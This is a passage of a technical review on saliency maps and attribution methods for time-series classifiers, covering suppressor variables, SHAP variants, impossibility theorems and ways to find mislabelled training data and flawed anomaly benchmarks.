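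Some methods seem to have this bias. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to estimate the height of the P-wave, R-peak or T-wave in each lead, so they knew which wave should matter. Integrated Gradients, LRP and GradCAM assigned the most relevance to the R-peak even when the task was to measure the P-wave or T-wave. According to the paper's text, only the plain gradient highlighted the right wave most strongly in all six experiments, so the researchers used it for their averaged maps. But according to a figure caption in the same paper, all four methods favoured the QRS complex.

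This weakens some of the results from Bender and colleagues, who relied on Integrated Gradients. The high scores on the QRS complexes may come partly from the method's bias towards tall peaks. Their finding about P-waves is more convincing, because that bias can't explain high scores on such a small wave. They also found that Integrated Gradients and several versions of LRP gave different maps, and that noise and baseline drift received high scores, often in recordings that the network misclassified. They conclude that the artefacts interfered with the classification. This is likely, but testing it would require removing the artefacts and running the network again.

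The test with wave heights isn't conclusive either. A network might find the P-wave by first locating the R-peak, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, a map that highlights the R-peak is faithful, and it failed the test because it was implausible.

The agreement on leads is better evidence than the agreement on timing. A bias toward tall peaks doesn't easily explain why the maps highlighted V1 and V2 for damage to the front wall but mostly other leads for damage to the lower wall.

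Wagner and colleagues also trained a network to recognise heart attacks without labels for which wall of the heart was affected. When they sorted 1,952 heart attack recordings into two groups by their maps, the groups matched the damaged wall in 90% of cases. Sorting by the heartbeats themselves matched 75%, and sorting by the network's internal features matched 61%, less than the 64% from assigning every recording to the lower wall. They chose the sorting procedures that best fitted the known answers, so these figures are upper limits. Still, the maps made it easier to find a real difference between patients.

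They then sorted recordings of one kind of front-wall heart attack that had no known subtypes. Sorting by one network's maps produced a group in which 69% of the recordings came from women, compared with 53% of all such recordings. The researchers examined ten of the women's recordings in this group and concluded that they would count as normal variants under modern standards. This discovery is useful, but the network's predictions already suggested it, since its average probability for "normal" was 0.41 in this group and 0.09 over all recordings of this kind.

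Three checks would make agreement with the textbook more informative. First, researchers could name the expected segments and leads before computing any maps, then count the misses. Each diagnosis has several rules, so one will often fit if it is chosen after seeing the map. Second, they could compare the map for each diagnosis with the rules for the others. Third, they could repeat the averaging on a network with random weights. If these comparisons produced nearly as much agreement, the match would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. Even with these checks, agreement would be unsurprising, because doctors used these rules to label the recordings, and an accurate network has probably learned something close to them.

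### A reading that only cancels noise

Suppose a map is faithful. The highlighted readings may still have nothing to do with the label. Imagine a sensor whose level drifts from one recording to the next. An early reading contains only the drift $d$, and a later one contains the drift plus a signal $s$, which is either 1 or −1. The label is the sign of $s$, and the drift is unrelated to it. The model subtracts the early reading from the later one:

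$$f = (s + d) - d = s$$

The model is always right. Gradient times input scores the later reading at its own value and the early reading at the negative of its value.

| Signal $s$ | Drift $d$ | Early reading | Later reading | Score of early | Score of later | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
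| +1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

In the first row, the early reading has the larger score, and setting it to zero flips the prediction from −1 to +1. A perturbation test therefore confirms the map, and the map is faithful, because the model needs the early reading to remove the drift. But the early reading alone predicts the label no better than chance, and the later reading, which contains the whole signal, appears to count against the correct answer.

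The early reading is a suppressor, an input unrelated to the label that the model needs in order to cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct for this, and a saliency method will give age a high score. A doctor could easily and wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at certain ages.

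The same mistake could affect decisions about fairness. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the score doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or removing an effect of sex from another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large the effect can be. In their example, one input contains signal and noise, the other contains only noise, and the two noises have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear model have the ratio

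$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input, so looking only at the highest scores doesn't rule out the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP assign importance to it. The standard perturbation test does too, so it can't detect this problem.

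All the methods that gave the suppressor zero use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the drift example, this covariance is 0 for the early reading and 1 for the later one. Haufe and colleagues mention two newer versions for nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which reject suppressors under certain conditions.

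A reading can help determine the label without being associated with it on its own. Suppose the label is 1 when two readings have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Neither reading alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method is unfit for interpretation unless a nonzero score guarantees that the input is statistically associated with the label. This is too strict in general, because a method that met the requirement would have to give both readings a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues accept that inputs that interact need a different definition of importance. Finding no association between a highlighted reading and the label is therefore a reason to suspect a suppressor, but it doesn't prove there is one.

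Suppressors are probably common in time series, because models often have to compare a reading with a quiet stretch or a reference channel to detect that it is high. Someone checking where a label starts should therefore expect a faithful map to highlight some of the baseline before the event.

### Credit for a reading that the model ignores

An input can also receive credit although the model never reads it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* considers two successive readings where the second equals $\delta$ times the first plus random noise, and a model that outputs $\beta$ times the second. If the first reading is $x$ and its average is $\mu$, the expected output differs from the average output by

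$$\beta\,\delta\,(x - \mu)$$

A score that measures how much the first reading changes the expected output is therefore positive, although changing this reading alone would do nothing.

Whether SHAP makes this mistake depends on how it fills in hidden readings. Suppose both readings average zero but are 2 in this case, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. Conditional SHAP fills in values that fit the visible readings. Revealing the first reading alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, but revealing it after the second changes nothing. SHAP averages these two changes, so the first reading gets 0.9 and the second gets the remaining 1.1. Interventional SHAP fills in hidden readings without regard to the visible ones, so the first reading gets 0 and the second gets 2.

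*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* states that both versions give credit to the unused reading, but its own experiment contradicts this. Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all correctly gave it zero. ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series, gave it 1.27, so the paper's criticism applies to some methods but not to SHAP in general.

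The paper's other example is more debatable. In it, the second reading is always $\delta$ times the first, and a new model adds a multiple of (second − $\delta$ × first) to its output. This term is zero on all real data, so the paper says the first reading should get no credit. Kernel SHAP and the gradient methods give it some credit. But the model does use the first reading, and a sensor fault that broke the relationship would change the output. By the paper's own definition, the second reading should get no credit either, because the first determines it.

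FIT and WinIT, two methods that fill in hidden values from a learned model of the data, assigned zero importance to the first reading in both examples. They also did this when the model being explained used that reading, so they may overlook such inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of SHAP depends on the application. An auditor needs the interventional version to find out whether a model uses a particular sensor. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know which readings contain the information behind a prediction, whether or not the model uses them directly. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the choice between model and data and describes conditional SHAP as true to both, but it still favors interventional SHAP for a court case and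 conditional SHAP for a hospital.

Credit for an unused input can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Conditional SHAP can give credit to race even if the model never receives it directly, which may help to reveal the stand-in. The paper also points out drawbacks of both versions of SHAP, since conditional SHAP requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another and interventional SHAP runs the model on unnatural inputs.

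Correlation also makes rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP on two correlated inputs. When the inputs had equal effects, which one ranked higher was close to random with both versions. That is reasonable, because equal inputs should tie, but when the effects differed slightly, the order still reversed in 48% of cases with one version and 34% with the other. Neighbouring time steps are often strongly correlated, so an auditor shouldn't read much into which step ranks highest within a highlighted stretch.

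### What a score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores can fail to show how a model responds to small changes in its input.

The theorem covers all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear, in the sense used here, if it gives each input of a model that sums separate functions of each input the score that input would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

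The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, as a baseline of zero usually does. It further assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this condition.

A model with one reading shows why the theorem holds. If the reading is 2 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be $f(2) - f(0)$. In each of these models, the output starts at 0, and the last trend continues past 2:

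| Output as the reading goes from 0 to 2 | Score | Effect of a slightly higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 3 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then falls to 0 | 0 | Output falls |

The first model is the example that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the plain gradient. But the gradient of zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what a small change would do. The scores in the table all correctly describe the difference from the baseline, but they don't show the effect of a small change.

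Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same is possible with any number of inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether the model responds to a suspected cue. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. In the worst case over all the possible models,

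$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss predicts the effect of changing a reading as well as the reading's score does, so a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the reading raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

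The experiments included no time series. The image tests concerned single pixels, which rarely have much effect on their own, so the tests are better evidence about single readings in a time series than about whole stretches of it. The theorem doesn't cover GradCAM, whose scores don't add up in this way, but that isn't evidence in GradCAM's favour.

### Replies to the theorem

The models in the table have at most two straight pieces, so the theorem is more surprising than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. That paper calls it unsurprising because nobody should expect one score per input to describe a highly nonlinear model. The paper adds its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring whole groups instead, which avoids dividing credit among neighbouring time steps. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend their proof to groups, so a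 complete and linear method has the same problem when it scores groups.

Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers it too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It defines explanations for functions that are 1 inside some region and 0 outside, then combines them to explain a full model. Whether people accept the result then depends on whether they accept the explanations of these simple functions.

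*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) offers a more practical reply. It first confirms part of the problem by constructing a model that depends on an input whose SHAP value is zero for every possible example in the data. SHAP misses this dependence because it also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, and the model's outputs on those combinations can cancel the effect.

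Their solution is to shuffle the values of each input separately across the dataset and average the size of the SHAP values over the shuffled examples. They prove that if this average is small, removing the input has little effect on the model's output. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even if its estimates of the SHAP values are poor. But it applies only to averages over a dataset, not to a single map. Shuffled time series also look very unnatural, so a large average may reflect model behaviour that never occurs on real recordings.

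### What direct queries can settle

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to an input, an auditor can try different values of that input and watch the output. If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ random values from a range of width $\delta$ detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

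and never report a response that doesn't exist. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries detect the response with a probability of 92%. In practice $L$ is usually unknown and may be much larger. With $L = 10$, reaching 90% takes 57 queries.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs already require about 20,000, so nobody can search a whole recording this way. But an auditor with a specific suspicion can often reduce it to one number, such as the loudness of a hum or the height of the P-waves, and vary only that. For example, if the network examined by Bender and colleagues really uses P-waves as evidence against atrial fibrillation, flattening them in healthy recordings should raise the probability it assigns to the disease.

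Queries can also reveal that a reading is a suppressor. In the first row of the drift example, lowering the early reading by 2 flips the prediction, but lowering both readings by 2 leaves the output at −1. The model therefore uses only the difference between them. To find out whether the early reading can predict the label, the auditor has to compare that reading with the labels across many recordings.

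## Using maps to find faulty labels

A label on a time series can have the wrong timing or the wrong class. A segment labelled "tightening a screw" may run past the end of the action, or the worker may have been loosening the screw. Researchers have suggested using saliency maps to find both kinds of error. For timing errors, the main evidence is a single study of an electric screwdriver, which reports no check of the labels it identifies as suspect. For wrong classes, there is much better evidence for methods that rank the training examples without using maps.

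### Scoring a map against a labelled segment

The localization score of Löffler and colleagues applies to segmentation and measures how much of each labelled segment a map highlights. A step counts as a hit if its saliency in at least one channel exceeds a fraction $\theta$ of the highest absolute saliency in the map, and if the network also predicts the labelled class there. The score for one segment is

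$$S = \alpha \cdot \text{existence} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{overlap}$$

Existence is 1 if the segment contains at least one hit and 0 if it contains none. Overlap is the weighted share of the segment that consists of hits:

$$\text{overlap} = \gamma \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in H} \delta(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta(i)}$$

$n$ is the length of the segment, $H$ is the set of hits and $\delta(i)$ is the weight of step $i$. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 if the hits form one unbroken stretch and can be lower if they are scattered, for example ½ for two stretches.

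*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced these terms to judge anomaly detectors. It includes the existence term because an alarm that catches only part of a machine fault may still be very useful, and the weights because an early alarm may be more useful than a late one. Löffler and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 1, so a single hit gets no bonus and scattered hits get no penalty. They average the score over all labelled segments.

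Suppose a segment has ten equal bins, and bins 3 to 7 are hits:

| Weighting | Weights of bins 1 to 10 | Weight of bins 3 to 7 | Total weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 each | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Front | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 55 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 21 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Back | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 25 | 55 | 0.45 |

The high middle score shows the hits lie mostly in the centre. With $\gamma$ at 1, the front and back scores average to the flat score, because each bin's front and back weights add up to the same number (here 11). A front score above the back score therefore means the hits are, on average, closer to the start than the end, as they are slightly here.

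The choice of threshold can change whether a label looks faulty. Suppose the ten bins have saliencies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\theta = 0.5$, bins 3 to 7 are hits, and the label seems to run three bins too long. With $\theta = 0.25$, bins 2 to 9 are hits, the flat score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the label seems about right. A single noisy spike can also change the result. If bin 5 had a saliency of 2.0, it would be the only hit at $\theta = 0.5$, and the flat score would drop to 0.10. Smooth maps therefore have an advantage regardless of where the network found its evidence.

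The score also excludes everything outside the segment, so a map that highlights the whole recording gets a perfect score as long as the network predicts the right classes. Tatbul and colleagues define a matching precision, which measures how much of each highlighted stretch lies inside a label. If the label covers 10 steps of a 100-step recording and the map highlights all 100, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1. Löffler and colleagues say their score can be adapted to salient steps outside the label, but they report only recall. An auditor who adds precision should count every highlighted step, even where the network predicts another class, because a model that relies on a cue just outside the segment may still classify the steps containing the cue correctly.

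### The electric screwdriver

Löffler and colleagues tried the score on nine-channel recordings of motion and magnetic-field data from an electric screwdriver. The recordings are part of a project that attaches sensors to hand-held tools. According to FAU's *New Paper* (2020), a university announcement, the project aims to close a gap in factory quality control, which covers manual steps less well than automated ones.

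They trained two segmentation networks. U-Time, a convolutional network that compresses the series and then expands it back to full length, classified 83% of the time steps correctly. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the series forwards and backwards, reached 85%.

On U-Time, GradCAM covered the labelled segments almost perfectly. The other methods' maps were noisy and matched the labels only marginally, and Kernel SHAP seemed to assign its scores at random. The hits lay more in the middle of the segments than near either end. In the paper's example, saliency falls below the threshold of 0.5 before the labelled segment ends. Löffler and colleagues took this as a sign that the annotators had drawn the segments longer than necessary.

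No method gave satisfactory maps for the LSTM, even though it was slightly more accurate. GradCAM and guided GradCAM don't apply to the LSTM because they need convolutional layers.

The results don't show that the labels are too long, although they may well be. A network may need only the middle of an action to recognise it. Near the edges of a segment, a convolutional filter also takes in readings from before or after the action, so the clearest evidence is probably in the middle even if the label is exact. The network can then classify the last few steps from the steps just before them, and a faithful saliency map will fade before the end of the segment even though the label is correct.

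The attribution methods may also be responsible. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave each group of four neighbouring steps a single score here, so they couldn't locate an edge more precisely than four steps. Noise in most of the maps also makes the position of any edge uncertain.

The scores also don't show specifically that the labels end too late. If that were the only error, the front score should be higher than the back score. A high middle score could mean that the labels are too long at both ends, but it could equally mean that the network needs only the middle.

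GradCAM's result is also hard to reconcile with labels that are too long. Its map fills the labeled segments almost completely, so if those segments extend past the action, the map highlights time in which nothing relevant happened. Löffler and colleagues praise GradCAM's localization and suspect that the labels are too long, but each conclusion weakens the other. Faithfulness tests could help decide between them, but the paper reports no sanity-check or perturbation scores for the segmentation networks.

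The suspicion about the screwdriver labels is unconfirmed, because the paper doesn't report that anyone went back to the recordings, corrected the segments or retrained a network on them. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Löffler and colleagues describe five measures instead of six and a case study with classification models, and they don't mention localization or faulty labels.

### Why GradCAM fits the labels so well

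GradCAM can get a perfect localization score simply because its resolution is coarse. Suppose a map has one value for every ten time steps. The value at the centre of a ten-step segment is 1, and the neighbouring values are 0. Interpolating the map to full length gives a triangle, with values of 0.95 at the segment's two central steps and 0.55 at its first and last steps. All ten steps exceed half the maximum, so the score is 1, even if the network reacted to a single-step jolt.

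The map would look the same if the action had lasted only six steps and the annotator had added four by mistake, because a map can't reveal errors smaller than its resolution.

Another explanation is possible for U-Time. Its last convolutional layers come just before the final predictions, after the network has expanded the compressed series. A GradCAM map from these layers may largely repeat the predicted segments, regardless of which readings the earlier layers used. The map's overlap with the labels would then mainly measure the network's accuracy, which an auditor can check without a map.

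### Checking a suspicious boundary

Before interpreting a gap between the end of the saliency and the end of the label, an auditor needs to know how large the gap is when the label is correct. To measure this, the auditor can add an artificial event of known length, such as a 50-step burst of vibration, to quiet recordings, label it exactly, train the same kind of network and check where the saliency stops. If it stops 15 steps before the end of these correct labels, a 15-step gap on real data is no reason to suspect the annotators.

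The next step is to lengthen the labels by 20 steps and retrain. If the saliency stays where it was, the gap grows to 35 steps, and the method can detect this kind of error. If the saliency moves with the labels, the method can't detect it. Artificial events are simpler than real ones, so the method could pass this test and still fail on real factory data, but failing the test would be a good reason to stop.

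Comparing the labels with the network's predictions is even simpler. The auditor trains a network on some recordings, uses it to predict the segments in others, and looks for labels that start or end far from the predicted boundary. This finds careless individual errors without any attribution method. It doesn't find systematic errors, because if every label runs two seconds too long, the network learns to predict segments that are two seconds too long.

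A saliency map could have an advantage with systematic errors, such as labels that always run two seconds past the end of the action. The network must use some evidence to predict those extra seconds, and a faithful map might show that this evidence always ends before the label does. However, these errors are also the easiest to confuse with a network that needs only the middle of an action, because its evidence would end early even if the labels were correct. To tell the two apart, someone has to check a sample of the segments against independent evidence, such as a video of the worker or the motor's current.

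### Flipped labels and nearly identical maps

A saliency map might look odd if the series is mislabeled. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on photographs in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They then compared an image's map from a network trained with the correct label for that image with its map from a network trained with the wrong label.

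The two maps were nearly alike for every method Adebayo and colleagues tested, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and several versions of LRP. The structural similarity (SSIM) ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. They conclude that the methods might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples. Participants in their user study did reject the model with flipped labels, but mostly because of its predictions.

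The comparison tested the maps under easier conditions than an auditor would face. An auditor who suspects a label has only the network trained with that label, and can't compare its map with one from a network trained with the correct label.

The maps could be faithful and still look similar. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on its training data. If the flipped labels were counted as correct, a network that had learned none of them could have reached at most 90%, and one that had learned them all could have reached 100%. The network may therefore have learned only about a third of the flipped labels and still recognised the right animal in many of the other mislabelled images. A faithful map of those images should look normal.

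A network that has learned a wrong label may still rely on the same part of the input as a network that has learned the correct one. For example, it can use the pixels that show a dog to classify the picture as "bird". With two classes and a single output, the gradients for "bird" and "dog" differ only in sign, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The gradient maps in this experiment used absolute values, which removed that difference.

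There seems to be no equivalent experiment on time series. An auditor could easily run one by flipping the labels of some recordings and checking whether any property of the maps separates those recordings from the rest. Until such a test succeeds on similar data, an ordinary-looking map is not evidence that a label is correct.

### Ranking examples by loss, confidence or influence

A more direct approach is to rank the training examples by how badly their labels fit what the network has learned. The simplest ranking uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. The loss rises from 0.01 to 4.6 as this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

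The loss works best early in training. Networks tend to learn what many examples have in common before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong label at first has a high loss. After enough training, the network has memorised it and the loss is low. Several methods therefore record the whole course of training. The area under the margin averages the difference between the network's raw score for the given label, $z_y$, and its highest score for any other class over $T$ passes through the data:

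$$\mathrm{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{t} - \max_{i \ne y} z_i^{t}\Big)$$

For example, the differences over five passes might be −4, −2, −1, 1 and 1 for a wrong label, and 1, 3, 5, 5 and 6 for a correct one. Both are positive at the end, but the averages are −1 and 4. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) describes this measure and a related one, which records the average probability of the given label over training and how much that probability varies. To choose a cutoff, users can assign labels that are certainly wrong to some examples and check those examples' averages.

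Confident learning doesn't need a record of training, but it does require training several new models. Each model predicts the classes of examples that it was not trained on, so it can't have memorised their labels. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (2026) explains that the method uses these predictions to estimate how many examples of each class are labelled as each other class, and then removes the likely errors. When time series data are split for training and prediction, all windows from one recording must stay together. Otherwise a model may be trained on a window that overlaps the one it has to classify and shares its wrong label.

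Influence methods estimate how much a training example affects the model. An example's self-influence is its effect on the model's prediction for that same example. Self-influence tends to be high for mislabeled examples, because little else in the data supports their labels.

### When the network has memorised the errors

An auditor often receives only a finished model and its training data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with image and text data. It uses AUROC to measure how well each score separates wrong labels from correct ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Once the network had memorised 99–100% of the wrong labels, the loss, gradient size and self-influence had AUROCs of only 0.73 to 0.76 on the noisiest human labels in the main image collection.

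Their own method raised it to between 0.94 and 0.96. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the network's weights $\theta$, whereas a saliency map uses gradients with respect to the input. If $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$, this gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(y) = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta\, \varphi^y$$

where $\varphi^y$ is the gap between the score for label $y$ and a weighted average of the scores for the other classes. Memorising a label pushes $p_y$ towards 1 and shrinks the gradient. At a probability of 0.99 the factor $1-p_y$ is 50 times smaller than at 0.5. Dividing the gradient by its total size removes this factor and leaves only the pattern of which weights the example would change.

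Li and colleagues compare this pattern with the average pattern of each class. They then relabel the example as whichever other class it most resembles and compute the pattern again. If the new label fits better, they flag the example.

The table shows the share of labels that each method flagged as wrong after 2 and 40 passes through the training data. The third method flags an example if most of its ten nearest neighbours, judged by the network's internal features, have a different label.

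| Percentage of labels flagged | 10 classes, 39.4% wrong | 100 classes, 41.3% wrong | 100 classes, none wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label, 2 passes | 39.5 | 42.0 | 8.8 |
| Prediction differs from label, 40 passes | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbours disagree, 2 passes | 45.0 | 50.8 | 10.0 |
| Nearest neighbours disagree, 40 passes | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method, 2 passes | 38.8 | 40.3 | 9.0 |
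| Li and colleagues' method, 40 passes | 28.9 | 19.2 | 1.0 |

After two training passes, simply comparing the prediction with the label gave almost exactly the right number of errors, but after 40 it found almost none. It therefore helps to save an early copy of the network if you control the training. However, early in training all three methods also flagged about 9–10% of the labels in a collection without known errors (last column).

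Li and colleagues also compared their method with confident learning on one of their networks. The two methods separated wrong from correct labels about equally well (0.958 for theirs and 0.969 for confident learning). Confident learning flagged more labels, but 85% of its flags were right, compared with 94% for theirs. It also took about 23 minutes and four extra rounds of training, while their method took 14 seconds.

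Their method mainly missed errors that are easy to make. In one collection, it found 54% of the wrong labels that named a class very different from the correct one, but only 28% of those that named a related class. This could be a serious limitation for sensor data, where similar activities are likely to be confused, such as walking on level ground and walking up a gentle slope.

A flagged label can also be correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined 1,892 images for which none of the 66 classifiers in one group predicted the given label. Of these images, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. Unanimous disagreement with a label is thus a strong warning sign, but deleting all these images would have removed more than 700 correctly labelled ones, which are probably the unusual cases most useful for training a model.

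Correcting labels can reduce a model's errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) looks for medical images that may be mislabelled. It models each class as a cloud of points in the network's internal features and flags images that fit another class better than the one they are labelled with. In one example, training on the corrected data reduced errors on the test set by 33.8%.

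All these results come from images or text. Comparable tests from 2025 or 2026 on time series seem rare or missing, so it isn't clear which ranking would do best there. The rankings need only a classifier and aren't specific to images.

### Mislabelled anomaly benchmarks

Some of the best-documented label errors in time series are in public datasets for testing anomaly detectors. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a university laboratory, and concluded that all appear to contain wrong labels.

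In one Yahoo series, only one of two almost identical sudden drops is labelled an anomaly. In another, only part of a flat line is labelled. A NASA series has three stretches where a varying signal freezes, but only one is labelled. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserve a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest march. They also argue that the anomaly attributed to the city's marathon was caused by the clocks changing that day.

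They found these errors by plotting the data and comparing similar stretches, without attribution methods. They acknowledge that the collections' creators may have had information that justifies some of the labels. Still, they recommend abandoning all four collections, because a detector loses points for finding the unlabelled protest march.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose *TimeInf*, an influence method for time series that could help automate such checks. Ordinary influence methods treat training examples as independent, but neighbouring readings depend on each other. TimeInf fits a model that predicts each reading from the ones before it, calculates the self-influence of overlapping blocks of readings, and scores each reading by the average over the blocks that contain it.

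For a model that predicts each reading $x_{t+1}$ from the previous reading $x_t$ with an error of $e$, the size of a block's self-influence is

$$e^2 \cdot \frac{x_t^2}{\text{average of } x^2}$$

Suppose the model predicts that every reading will equal the one before, the average squared reading over a long recording is 4, and part of the recording reads 2, 2, 5, 2, 2. The block (2, 5) has an error of 3 and a self-influence of 9. The block (5, 2) has an error of the same size but starts from a larger reading, so its self-influence is 56.25. Both (2, 2) blocks have a self-influence of 0. Averaging the self-influence of the two blocks that contain each reading gives 32.6 for the 5, 4.5 for the 2 just before it and 28.1 for the 2 just after it.

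The spike gets the highest score, but the normal reading after it scores almost as high. Zhang and colleagues used blocks of 100 readings in their main experiments, so a single strange reading can affect the scores of up to 99 readings on either side. This makes TimeInf better suited to finding suspicious stretches than to checking exactly where a label should begin or end.

TimeInf separated anomalous readings from normal ones better than nine other methods on all five main datasets, usually by a small margin, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.87. The paper says that every other method had an AUROC below 0.65 on one dataset, but its own results show one of them at 0.74, against 0.79 for TimeInf. When each reading was labeled as anomalous or normal, TimeInf had the best F1 score on only two of the five datasets.

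These results measure agreement with existing labels, and four of the five datasets come from the collections that Wu and Keogh advise against using. On four other datasets, TimeInf did about as well as an older method, Isolation Forest, or slightly worse, and Zhang and colleagues blame the labels. In their example from the Numenta data, a labelled stretch looks mostly normal, while TimeInf detects an obvious disturbance that has no label. Isolation Forest scored better because it agreed more closely with the labels.

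The examples look convincing, but the argument is risky as a general method. If we credit a detector when it agrees with the labels and blame the labels when it doesn't, no result can count against the detector. Zhang and colleagues provide no corrected labels that would settle which is wrong. TimeInf's disagreements with the labels are best treated as places to check.

Wu and Keogh often used information from outside the series when building their own replacement collection. In one case, the anomaly is a subtle change in a pulse signal measured by a sensor on the skin. They could be confident in the label because an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time showed an abnormal heartbeat there and nowhere else. They also note that a detector may report an anomaly at the start, middle or end of the window it analysed. Anyone comparing such scores with the edges of a label should correct for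 this first, or every label will seem off by the same amount.

### What a map adds to a flagged series

Once a ranking has flagged a series, a saliency map can help find out why. Its most obvious use is to save time, since a reviewer checking a suspicious label on a ten-minute recording can start with the stretch that led the model to score another class higher.

Comparing the saliency maps for the labeled class and the predicted class is more useful than looking at either one alone. Suppose a ten-second window is labeled "sitting", but the model predicts "walking". If the map for "walking" highlights the first six seconds and the map for "sitting" highlights the last four, the window probably contains both activities, and splitting it may be better than changing its label. If both maps highlight the same stretch, both predictions depend on one event that the model doesn't classify clearly,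 and the reviewer has to decide which class it belongs to.

Both maps should come from a model that didn't train on the series being checked. If the model has memorised a wrong label, the map for that label may highlight whatever the model used to memorise the series, such as a chance burst of noise. Confident learning already produces suitable models, so using them takes little extra work.

An auditor can also search other recordings for stretches similar to the highlighted one and check their labels. If a recording is labeled "walking" but 18 of the 20 closest matches to its highlighted stretch are labeled "cycling", the "walking" label is suspect, though the model may also have picked a stretch that is typical of neither activity. *EXCODER* (2026) proposes a score based on a similar idea to check explanations. It measures how well salient stretches agree with the distribution of labels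 in the training data, and the same comparison could help to check labels.

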